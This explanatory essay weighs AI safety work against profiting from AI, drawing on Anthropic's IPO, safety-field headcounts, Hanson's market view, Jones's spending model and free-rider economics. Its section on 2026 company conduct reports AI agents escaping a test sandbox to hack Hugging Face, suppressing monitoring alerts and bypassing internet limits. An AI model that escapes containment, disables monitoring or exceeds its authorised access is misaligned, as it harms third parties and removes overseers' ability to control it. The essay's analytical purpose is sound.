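# Whether to put effort into AI safety or into profiting from AI

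## What is being compared

AI safety work is paid or voluntary work mainly intended to reduce serious harm from AI systems, through research, testing, policy or advocacy. Profiting from AI means increasing one's own income or wealth through AI-related wages, businesses, shares or other investments. People disagree about how to divide effort between the two. Some think a small group of full-time specialists should handle the dangers while most people pursue the economic opportunities. Others think safety needs far more people and money, and still others think it needs hardly any yet.

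A software engineer in late 2026 could join an AI safety organisation, join an AI company that pays partly in shares, or start a business that uses AI.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a New York Times calculation about employees who received options in 2024, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Options on $1 million of stock have on average turned into about $66 million of stock, which employees keep if they stay until the award vests. For an award made to the engineer in 2026 to grow as much, Anthropic would have to be worth about $100 trillion, roughly three times what the United States produces in a year. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, expects very junior early staff to make more than very senior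 people who joined just before the listing, according to *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (Khaleej Times, 2026). She could look for similar growth at a younger company, but she would have to pick the right one. Weinberg points out that outsiders had little reason in 2024 to expect Anthropic to grow so large, because its sales the year before were only about $41 million.

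If the engineer started her own business, she would be a buyer of AI. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Many firms evidently find the models useful at that price, though the number of customers does not measure how many profit from using them. The price is also falling. Cheaper new versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Both the engineer's business and its competitors would benefit from such savings.

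If the safety organisation is a charity or a government institute, it has no shares to give her. But the options overlap a little, because a few people have safety jobs that come with shares. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations that do technical safety research. They include METR, which tests what AI models can do, and the British government's AI Security Institute, but also Anthropic itself, with an estimated 40 people.

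### Two decisions

How a society should divide its effort between AI safety and profiting from AI is a separate decision from what this engineer should do. People debating AI safety often treat the two as the same.

A society decides how much money and how many people to commit, and what rules to set. It can also use tools that no single person has. For example, Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business, suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research, as Gilson (2026) reports. The engineer can direct only her own work and money.

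*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. One FTE is one person working full-time for a year, or part-time work that adds up to the same amount. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published output and a final intuitive guess. One commenter argued from the pattern of past revisions that it might be 50 to 100% too low. Even so, the field is small beside the industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development since 2010, though these are advertisements over sixteen years, not current workers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people whose job is to make AI safe might fit on a single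 transatlantic flight.

Suppose a society needs 2,000 specialists and has 1,100, leaving it 900 short. If 20,000 people hear about the shortage and all apply, at least 19,100 will spend months on the attempt and end up doing something else. If few applicants have the skills the open posts require, some of the 900 places will also stay empty. Telling people to apply would then be bad advice for most of them, even though society does need more specialists.

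Conversely, a society might have as many specialists as it needs, and a person with a rare skill should still join them because she would do the work better than whoever holds the post now.

The gap in these examples would exist even for an engineer who cared only about the good of humanity. She faces a different question from a government's because she is one person with particular skills, and other people will respond to the same shortage. If she also wants a house and a pension, her answer can differ even more from the government's.

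Two common arguments fail once the engineer's decision is kept separate from the society's. Her choice doesn't determine everybody else's, so the argument that nobody would make AI safe if everybody followed the money, which may be true, gives her no reason to turn down the shares. The society would still need 2,000 specialists even if each could say that she alone makes no difference, so that argument doesn't show that safety is not worth the effort.

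### Four positions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that a few specialists are enough for now. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people will understand the problem better once concrete systems exist, and that saving resources until then leaves more to work with. He granted that AI would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, but he put human-level AI at least a century away, and anyone who relies on his conclusion in 2026 has to ask whether that estimate still holds.

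Jones thinks AI safety is badly underfunded. Based on his modelling, a country like the United States should spend at least 1% of its yearly output on reducing the risk, though the right amount is zero in about a third of his scenarios. He does not think disaster is likely, but he told Gilson that a 1% chance would be enough to justify action on a large economic scale.

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, is a less clear-cut advocate of the view that most people should seek the gains from AI. He told a technology conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that great companies would come along in the meantime. According to Gilson (2024), he did not seem to be joking, and he then immediately announced that he had funded a new venture for AI safety research, which was OpenAI. At best, he holds the view only in part. A simpler argument for the view is that AI creates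 wealth, most people have no particular talent for safety research, and they do better for themselves and their customers by using AI.

Anthropic's founders encourage their staff to earn from AI and give part of the proceeds away. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares and receive a three-to-one match from the company, while later arrivals can pledge up to a quarter and receive a one-to-one match, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). Taking well-paid work in order to donate a large part of the income is usually called earning to give. These pledges go to charity in general, so only the part that reaches safety organisations funds safety.

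Hanson and Jones are arguing about what a society should do, while Altman's remark and the founders' advice concern what a person might do. The positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Someone can agree with Jones that the world spends far too little on safety and still tell the engineer to take the shares and donate.

### The terms

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A market crash, however bad, is not an existential risk, because people recover from it. Jones (2025) gives two examples in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* In the first, someone uses an AI model to design an extremely lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. In the second, no human intends harm, but a superintelligent system wipes people out on its own, perhaps without malice.

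The expected value of a choice is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Shares with a 1 in 100 chance of being worth $50 million, and otherwise worth nothing, have an expected value of $500,000. An engineer with rent to pay may sensibly prefer a certain $400,000, because expected value does not account for how much she would need the money if the shares turned out to be worthless.

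The value of a statistical life is the amount people or governments will pay to remove small risks of death, per death avoided. American agencies generally use about $10 million. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they pay $10 million in total and avoid one death on average. Jones applies the same calculation to a larger risk. Removing a 1% chance that one person dies is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, which is more than the yearly output per person of the United States (about $86,000), so a modest probability can lead to an enormous budget. The $10 million figure describes what people pay to avoid small risks to individuals, and applying it to the death of everyone requires further assumptions.

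Mitigation spending covers everything a society gives up to lower the risk from AI, including the output it forgoes by going slower. If a company holds back a finished model for six months of tests, the lost output counts along with the testers' wages.

An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people who have no part in the decision. If a company sells access to a model and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the harm to patients appears in neither party's accounts. Anthropic acknowledges in its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that its conduct affects outsiders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, but this duty doesn't specify how much weight those people's interests get.

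A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so private buyers fund too little of it. A published test that catches dangerous behaviour in AI models is an example, because it protects the sponsor's rivals and the public as much as the sponsor. Each would rather somebody else paid for it.

The last distinction matters most to the engineer. Suppose 1,000 specialists together prevent $1 billion of harm, an average of $1 million each. The marginal contribution is what the next person adds. It could be far lower than the average, say $100,000, if the best projects already have all the people they can use. It could also be higher, if she is a manager whom ten others need before they can start. Her decision depends on the marginal contribution, which has to allow for replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if she had not. If the runner-up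 for her job would have done it 90% as well, she adds the remaining 10%.

### The scale of each side in 2026

Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier, though Nolan notes that it still made an operating loss. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). The OECD's separate tally reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, so the total depends heavily on who is counting. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a severity scale for the incidents in the AI Incident Database, cautions that volunteers supply the reports, which biases the sample, and that a list of single incidents misses harm that builds up across many events, such as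 the loss of jobs. More reports may also reflect more use of AI, or more attention to it. None of these numbers measures existential risk, which concerns something that has not happened. Readers can learn a good deal from the trend if they expect the worst harm to be more of what has already been recorded, but very little if they fear a single catastrophe.

### The order of the questions

The social questions come before the personal ones, because the value of one more engineer in AI safety depends on how much would go undone without her. The first question is whether companies pursuing profit would make AI safe enough on their own. If they would, society has little reason to pay for more safety work, and the engineer can choose by salary and taste. Otherwise, the next questions are how much society should spend, then how many specialists the money should employ and when, since Hanson's objection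 is mostly about timing.

The engineer turns to her own situation only after that. She needs to know whether wealth from AI would protect her from the outcome she fears, either a catastrophe or a place in a permanent underclass of people who own no share in the technology. She also needs to estimate how much she in particular would add to safety work. Before she assumes she must choose between the offers, she should find out whether she can take the company's shares and support safety as well.

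## Whether profit-seeking would make AI safe enough by itself

A company that sells AI earns money only if people buy it, and few customers want a system that loses their files or breaks the law on their behalf. Whether that pressure is strong enough to make AI safe depends mostly on who bears the losses when a system goes wrong.

### The case for the market

Suppose the software engineer starts a business that uses AI to prepare tax returns for small shops. She charges $200 for a job that used to cost $500, so each shop saves $300 and she still makes a profit. A competitor who charges $150 saves the shops another $50, though neither of them set out to help anybody. If her system starts adding false deductions, the shops will pay penalties, warn other shopkeepers and go elsewhere. She therefore has a reason to test the system and find errors before her customers do, and that reason gets stronger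 the more she hopes to earn.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is similarly optimistic about AI as a whole. His June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, describes what Shin (2023) summarises as a utopia of shared wealth and very high productivity. He expects AI to tutor children, assist professionals, advance medicine and add jobs overall, according to NAB Amplify. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) discussed why the free market should decide AI's future.

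Andreessen also regards developing AI as a moral obligation. If an AI-designed drug would save 1,000 lives a year and a rule delayed it by a year, 1,000 people would die whom the drug would have saved. Caution can therefore harm people who had no part in the decision, as an accident caused by hurrying can.

The points above are mainly about benefits. Robin Hanson gives a fuller reason to expect safety in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He pictures many organisations supplying many AI systems, with several similarly able competitors in each area and rapid but mostly gradual progress. The organisations test and monitor their systems closely because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. When a system turns out to have the wrong goals, the harm falls mostly on its maker and customers, so both want to catch the mistake early.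 The worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad for the people involved but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

Hanson assumes that companies compete under law, so his position requires more than leaving them alone. He accepts that some failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible. For those cases, he would extend liability law and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. He also grants that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, though he considers this rare.

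Critics dispute the essay's premise that makers and customers roughly choose a system's values. Programmers write a tax program's rules line by line, but developers train a language model on examples and then test it to find out how it behaves. If they can't reliably give it the goals they want, a strong incentive to do so will not be enough.

Hanson's argument also assumes that failures will stay small compared with the world. He put the chance that a single system would suddenly improve itself beyond everybody's control at much less than 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% can accept everything he says about tax software and still expect the market to provide too little safety, because no company could pay for the damage.

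### What commercial AI has delivered

Generative AI has advanced furthest in software, so software is a reasonable place to look for the promised benefits. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included many people who were using AI privately.

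Developers who used all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made about 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program). Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software directly. The gains also shrank within a single generation of tools. Agents that write code alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, but proposed changes by only 65% and releases by only 20%.

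Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the reviewing and finishing that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If code and review counted equally in one stage of production, then at that elasticity, doubling the code without adding review would raise finished output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

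The researchers also checked whether people used the new software. The number of new apps rose clearly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit could lie.

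Developers might have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. The researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption, and they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI as a check. Randomised trials would give better evidence, but they have become hard to run. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which Becker and colleagues found that AI tools reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%. When METR (2026) tried to measure the effect again, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which is some evidence that they value the product. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up has probably grown.

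Outside software, most of the evidence is self-reported. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June. Eighty percent of those who use AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share had hardly changed in a year, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Top executives gave 654 of the roughly 1,490 answers about personal productivity, so the results reflect their experience more than that of ordinary staff.

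The public can gain a lot even when profits stay flat. If every tax preparer saves $300 on a return and competition forces all of them to cut their prices by $300, their profits stay the same and the shops that hire them receive the whole benefit. Andreessen could therefore accept the 37% without giving up much of his argument. The app figures are harder for him to explain, because people don't benefit from software they don't use, even if it is free or cheap.

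People who try to profit from AI seem to produce things that others want, though so far much less than one would expect from the increase in code. Neither study measured the harm that AI systems do to people who never bought them.

### Why selfish people buy too little safety

Charles Jones, whose model of safety spending sets how much a whole society should pay, treats the risk as depending on the total that everybody spends. Call this total X, and call the resulting risk of death δ(X), which falls as X rises. Let V be the value of a statistical life, $10 million. One more dollar reduces each person's risk by −δ′(X), the steepness of the curve at that point. Someone who cares only about herself values the reduction at −δ′(X) × V, and she stops spending when the last dollar is worth only a dollar to her:

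−δ′(X) × V = 1

The same dollar also protects everyone else. If N people benefit, a society that counts all of them should continue until

−N × δ′(X) × V = 1

The two conditions differ only by a factor of N. With 340 million Americans, the selfish spender stops when one more dollar would still do $340 million worth of good. If even the first dollar would bring her less than a dollar of benefit, she spends nothing.

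Suppose a new safety test would reduce everyone's risk of death by one in a billion. At $10 million a life, the test is worth 1 cent to each person and $3.4 million to 340 million Americans together. If it costs $1 million, society should buy it, but no selfish person would pay more than a cent towards it. Each person also gets the full benefit if the others pay, so a collection among selfish people would raise almost nothing. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

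The same selfish people would vote for a tax to fund the test, even though none of them would pay for it alone. Split equally, the $1 million would cost each of them about 0.3 cents, and each would gain a cent.

Jones calls his baseline calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. But his model has one decision-maker choose the spending for everyone, so it describes what selfish people should agree to jointly, not what they will do separately. He concludes that the actions of AI companies have huge effects on outsiders, and that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some people could be made better off without making anyone worse off.

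Real people are not entirely selfish. If the engineer values each stranger's life at one-thousandth of her own, the test is worth about $3,400 to her instead of a cent, which helps explain why anybody donates to AI safety. But she still counts only a thousandth of the benefit to the country, so donors like her would leave most worthwhile projects unfunded.

Companies have more at stake than individuals, because an accident can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and damage their reputation. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, which for Anthropic was about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. By this very rough estimate, a company that considered only its shareholders' losses would count less than one part in 2,000 of the harm from a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country.

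Free-riding is a problem for safety that protects everyone at once, such as research that rivals can copy or a decision to hold back a system that could harm many people besides its buyers. Customers still have reason to pay for safety that benefits them directly. A shopkeeper, for example, will pay extra for a tax program that makes fewer mistakes, because he gets the benefit even if nobody else pays.

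Even buyers may be poorly protected if they cannot see the danger. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks from the public (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November, at least eight states had sued over alleged harm to users, including dangerous medical advice (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the allegations are true, Hanson's exception for harm that customers cannot see applies to ChatGPT, one of the most widely used AI products.

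### How companies behaved in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had reached five customer datasets but had not affected its models, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

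Hugging Face and its customers had no say in how OpenAI ran the test, but the intrusion harmed them. Hanson could point out that the damage was limited and the rest of the world carried on, much as he predicted for such failures. The case fits less well with his claim that companies keep AI safe by testing it, because the accident happened during a test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California also alleges that, before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping.

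Monitoring may also be getting harder. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both points come from California's complaint, as described by the Associated Press. If both findings hold generally, testing and monitoring will not stay as cheap as Hanson assumed in 2023.

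OpenAI did delay some of its own work in response to the break-in. For two weeks it paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

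Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The shelved release is that year's best evidence for the market view. No court had ordered it, and OpenAI gave up sales while its competitors kept selling. But the product was also defective, because a customer who hires an agent to sort his invoices doesn't want it to exceed its instructions, and markets are good at discouraging defective products. The training pauses are harder to interpret. They followed an attack on another company, and MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by 4 August a group of 15 state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve evidence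 and warned that it might have broken state and federal law. OpenAI may have acted from conscience, concern for its customers or fear of the courts. Hanson counts the courts as part of the market, so the pauses fit his view whatever the motive, but they give less support to the view that companies need no outside pressure.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its revised policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

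Suppose that a three-month pause would cost a company $5 billion in sales, and that a rival is one month behind. If the company pauses alone, the rival builds the same dangerous system two months before the pause ends, so the company loses $5 billion to delay the danger by one month. If both paused, neither would lose customers to the other, and the danger would be delayed by the full three months. Each company might prefer the joint pause and still refuse to go first. A careful company that falls behind may also lose its influence over how others build AI, as a defender of Anthropic's change could argue, but keeping that influence doesn't protect the public from the system the leading companies are racing to build.

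OpenAI held back a model that its customers would have had reason to dislike, while Anthropic dropped a promise that would have mostly benefited people who aren't its customers. This is the pattern to expect if the free-rider argument is right, but evidence from two companies over one year can't establish that it is, especially since outsiders don't know all of the companies' reasons.

### Liability, audits and fines

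A law can make a company count harm to outsiders by making it pay for that harm. Suppose a $2 million test would remove a 10% chance that an AI agent does $50 million of damage to other firms. The test is worth doing because it prevents $5 million of expected harm, but a company that never has to pay for the damage saves $2 million by skipping it. If the law always makes the company pay, it will run the test, because skipping it would add $5 million to its expected costs.

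Victims often fail to discover who harmed them, or cannot prove it. If they win compensation only 30% of the time, the company's expected bill falls to $1.5 million, and skipping the test is profitable again. Courts can make up for this by awarding more than the damage done. Outside audits can instead raise the chance that the company has to pay. If they raise it to 60%, the expected bill rises to $3 million and the company does the test.

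The Hugging Face case shows how much depends on outsiders finding out about incidents. According to SGGP's account of the complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Anyone harmed in an undisclosed incident would have had little chance of suing.

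American courts have not yet decided whether a developer must pay for what its agents do when nobody told them to. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group has asked the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

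California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to CBS News, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has worked openly to fix the problem since the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

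Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take away any profit from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would come to $400,000. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue takes in that much in about three minutes. The penalties could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached. Giving up profits could also cost much more than $400,000, and a company that expects to lose whatever it gains by cutting corners has no financial reason to do so.

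Rules can also do harm. Hanson argues that fear of nuclear accidents led to regulations that have kept the world from realising most of nuclear power's potential for seventy years, and he worries that the same could happen with AI. Liability is less likely than a ban to block useful products, because a company can still release one if it is willing to pay for the damage. It also lets the company choose its own precautions, and the company usually knows more than a regulator about how its systems fail.

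But liability works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $50 billion has no more financial reason to avoid $5 trillion of damage than $50 billion, since either would bankrupt it. Hanson's proposal for compulsory insurance helps with losses that an insurer can cover, and gives the insurer reason to inspect the company and charge more for careless work. No insurer could cover the death of a country's population, and after an extinction nobody would be left to award or receive damages. For risks of that size, a government has to act before anyone is hurt, by fining companies that skip required tests, taxing dangerous activity or paying for safety work itself. It then has to decide how much reducing the risk is worth without any record of past damage.

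## How much a society should spend on reducing the risk

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Charles Jones starts from this figure and applies it to AI. In the same proportion, a 1% risk of death from AI would justify giving up about 13% of a year's output, or 1.3% a year for ten years. But Jones grants that there is little reason to think 4% was the right response to Covid, and the comparison ignores whether spending would reduce the risk from AI. He therefore uses a model to calculate the best amount to spend.

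### The choice between consumption and safety

Jones's single decision-maker is a typical person with an income y, which she divides between ordinary consumption c and spending on AI safety x, so that c + x = y. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. If she survives it, she has the rest of her life to enjoy, which is worth V. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and β is the discount over the whole period. She chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

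u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the wellbeing she gets from consumption, and δ(x) is the risk of extinction, which falls as she spends more. At the best choice,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing she would have got from consuming her last dollar. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If the right side is larger, she should move another dollar from consumption to safety.

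To get a number out of this, Jones has to say how the risk responds to money. He assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ0. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. If each of N people spends x, total spending is Nx, and α sets how quickly that total reduces the removable part.

α is hard to judge directly, so Jones instead uses ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's output on reducing it. He sets ξ at one half. Suppose the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending the first full year's output lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%. Further spending can bring the risk closer to 0.5% but not below it.

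### Working out the baseline

In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it can be removed, and the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million. She will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives, so her life will then be worth $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 times what an average American consumes in a year.

Her willingness to pay is the most she would give up to be rid of the removable risk. It is half of 1%, multiplied by 120, or 0.6 of a year's output. For small amounts of spending, Jones shows that the best share of output is roughly

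share = willingness to pay − 1/(ξT)

The second term is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, which leaves 0.4. By this formula, society should spend 40% of its output on AI safety every year for ten years.

Forty percent is far too large for a formula that assumes small amounts, as Jones points out. The full equation, with the baseline numbers put in, is

e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

When x is 0.158, both sides are about 3.0, so the exact answer is 15.8% of output. Diminishing returns alone would lower the answer from 40% to about 21%, because each further dollar has less removable risk left to reduce. The rest of the drop comes from the growing sacrifice, since a person who has already given up a tenth of her income misses the next dollar more than she missed the first.

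Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of output per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| A fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four fifths are removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| Spending is less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Spending is more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
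| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

A society has reason to spend less both when spending does little to reduce the risk and when it works so well that a smaller amount removes most of the risk that can be removed.

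Jones also ran the calculation 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share of that risk from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% of output in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs where it was zero fell to 12.8%.

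These percentages are shares of combinations of guesses, so the 65.1% is not the probability that society ought to spend at least 1%. Jones made every value within a range equally likely, and someone who thinks the low values are more likely will get more zeros.

### When the right amount is zero

In the approximate formula, the best share reaches zero when willingness to pay is no bigger than 1/(ξT). Rearranged, this gives Jones's rule for when to spend nothing:

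ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so society should spend something on reducing the risk. If only a tenth of the risk could be removed instead of half, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The same would be true if spending were five times less effective. If the risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3, and the best amount would again be zero.

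A sceptic of this spending can therefore be right without claiming that AI is perfectly safe. Robin Hanson, who thinks a sudden loss of control is very unlikely, could argue that the risk is too low to justify the spending. Someone who considers the danger serious could also oppose it by arguing that nobody yet knows how to do useful research on the problem.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

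The baseline answer fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of an $86,000 income for ten years would cost each American about $136,000 and lower their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000, about a quarter of the cost.

The discrepancy comes from the units in Jones's March 2025 draft. In the model, the typical person spends on safety for ten years and gets the full benefit of that spending. But the model measures the value of her life in units of one year's consumption and treats the ten-year period as one such year when calculating the cost, so it counts ten years of benefits and only one year of costs.

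If she pays for all ten, T drops out of the rule, and the right amount is zero whenever ξ × willingness to pay is below 1. In Jones's baseline that product is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the sceptic is then right. Most of the 10 million runs would also give zero.

After this correction, the table's ten-year answers still hold for somebody who expects a risk ten times as high, because charging the full cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. A share of 15.8% is right at a risk of 10%, and 8.3% is right at a risk of 5%. Even a little concern for future generations also raises the answer a great deal. If society counts one future generation the same size as the present one, as in the last row, the corrected answer at a 1% risk is about 5% of output a year.

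In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even for people who don't care about future generations. This could hold even if the existential risk is 1%, but only if safety spending works better than his baseline assumes.

### What the money has to achieve

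According to Jones, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to reduce existential risk without giving any weight to future generations. Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others emphasise the trillions of people who might live later. A government that counts only benefits to the present generation can use the method it already uses for road safety, and it doesn't have to persuade voters to make sacrifices for people who may never exist.

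A programme breaks even if it lowers the risk of everybody's death by its cost divided by $3,400 trillion, the total value of American lives. This calculation can be done without Jones's curve.

One percent of American output is about $290 billion, so spending that much every year for ten years costs $2.9 trillion. To be worth the cost, the programme has to lower a 1% risk by about 0.09 percentage points. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to the Public Affairs Council, Jones (2025) called $100 billion easy to justify. If that means $100 billion a year for ten years, the spending has to lower the same risk by about 0.03 percentage points. Both reductions seem possible, but neither is guaranteed, and I know of no way to predict them from existing data.

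The $10 million figure also reflects a choice about whose lives count. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), summarised Jones's case. A commenter objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which means $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, counting all 8 billion people alive, $1 billion of safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones is addressing governments, which already spend on their own citizens by the $10 million standard. That is a fair answer for governments, but it doesn't help a donor who can send the money anywhere.

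### How large the risk is

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and 10% responded. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

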